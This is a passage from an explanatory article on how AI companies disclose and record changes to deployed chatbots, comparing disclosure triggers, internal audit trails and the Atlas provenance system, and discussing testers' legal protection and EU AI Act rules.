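Somebody has to test the model to learn from either a notice or a log entry, and the companies' contracts can restrict that testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or have clauses that could be read that way. Cohere had the highest percentage score on the scorecard, but it prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have broader clauses about competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause,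 and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

The two researchers therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company. Without this protection, a researcher who learned from a log exactly when to start testing might still hesitate because of the contract.

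### Three proposals applied to the same changes

Three proposals would go beyond current notices. Abraham and Bucknall's triggers would require companies to disclose certain changes. The audit trail from Ojewale and colleagues would help an organization reconstruct its own decisions. Atlas, from Spoczynski and colleagues, would let outsiders verify where a model came from. Applied to three of the changes described earlier, they might have produced these records (a reconstruction):

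| Change | Disclosure triggers | Internal audit trail | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's new weights, 24 April 2025 | A notice if the change in behavior crossed a threshold | Version, test results and approval | Digests of the weights and a record of the training |
| ChatGPT's prompt edit, 27 April 2025 | A notice within the reporting period | The prompt version and who changed it | A digest, if the system covered prompts |
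| Grok's code update, 7 July 2025 | A notice, if xAI had noticed that the prompt changed | The software version and its approval | A digest of the software, if it ran on trusted hardware |

The component trigger's list of parts omits weights, sampling settings and serving code. New weights would be covered by the researchers' other triggers, which depend on measured changes in capability or behavior. The faulty sampling code behind some of Claude's bad answers in August 2025 might not have activated any of the triggers, since it affected only some requests and Anthropic's own evaluations had missed it.

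The value of a component notice also depends on the reporting period, which the researchers leave open. Anthropic removed the length limits in Claude Code's prompt after four days, so a daily notice could have appeared while they were still in force, but a weekly one could have come too late. With a 30-day period, even a notice about the reduced thinking time could have appeared after OpenAI had restored the old setting. A long period would still produce a useful history, but users would rarely learn of a temporary change while it was in effect.

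Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for their audit trail with an imagined hospital assistant, NoteAssist, which drafts doctors' notes and follow-up plans. Months after it is introduced, staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up. The staff need to know which version and prompt templates were active during each visit, and how often doctors accepted the drafts with few edits. No public log could contain the information about edits.

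The hospital's records would not be enough either. Suppose NoteAssist's maker used a model through an alias, and the provider pointed the alias to a different model in March. The hospital's trail would show the same model name before and after, so the investigators would need a notice or log entry from the provider to find out what had changed. Internal trails and public disclosure therefore complement each other, even though they have different readers.

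Atlas offers stronger evidence than either, because it relies on trusted hardware. Its prototype added less than 8% overhead to training, but the tests did not cover running a chatbot service. Atlas also assumes that the log's operator is honest, which would be a large assumption if OpenAI or xAI ran the log for its own chatbot. In 2025, Atlas named limited support for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, as a remaining obstacle. Apple's 2026 service uses security features in Nvidia's GPUs, so this obstacle appears to be shrinking.

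### What European rules treat as a change

Under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers must document their models, monitor them and report updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that these duties apply mainly to the model itself. They would tie their proposed triggers to the existing rules, so that a large change in capability would lead to a full new evaluation under Article 55 and a smaller measured drift in behavior to updated documentation under the code.

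As Ojewale and colleagues explain, Article 12 of the Act also calls for automatic logs in high-risk AI systems so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. These logs are for official investigations and would not help a ChatGPT subscriber find out whether her chatbot had changed overnight.

Companies will probably resist stricter duties, which would cost money and expose them to more audits. Abraham and Bucknall reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to disclose certain changes and retest their products. They argue that such duties can work in industries whose technology keeps changing, without claiming that chatbots are as dangerous as these products.

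The clearest numerical threshold identified so far for a substantial modification is in the European Commission's guidelines. It is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. The employee who made Grok talk about "white genocide" edited a text file, which required no model training, so an edit like that would never reach the threshold, however many people it affected.
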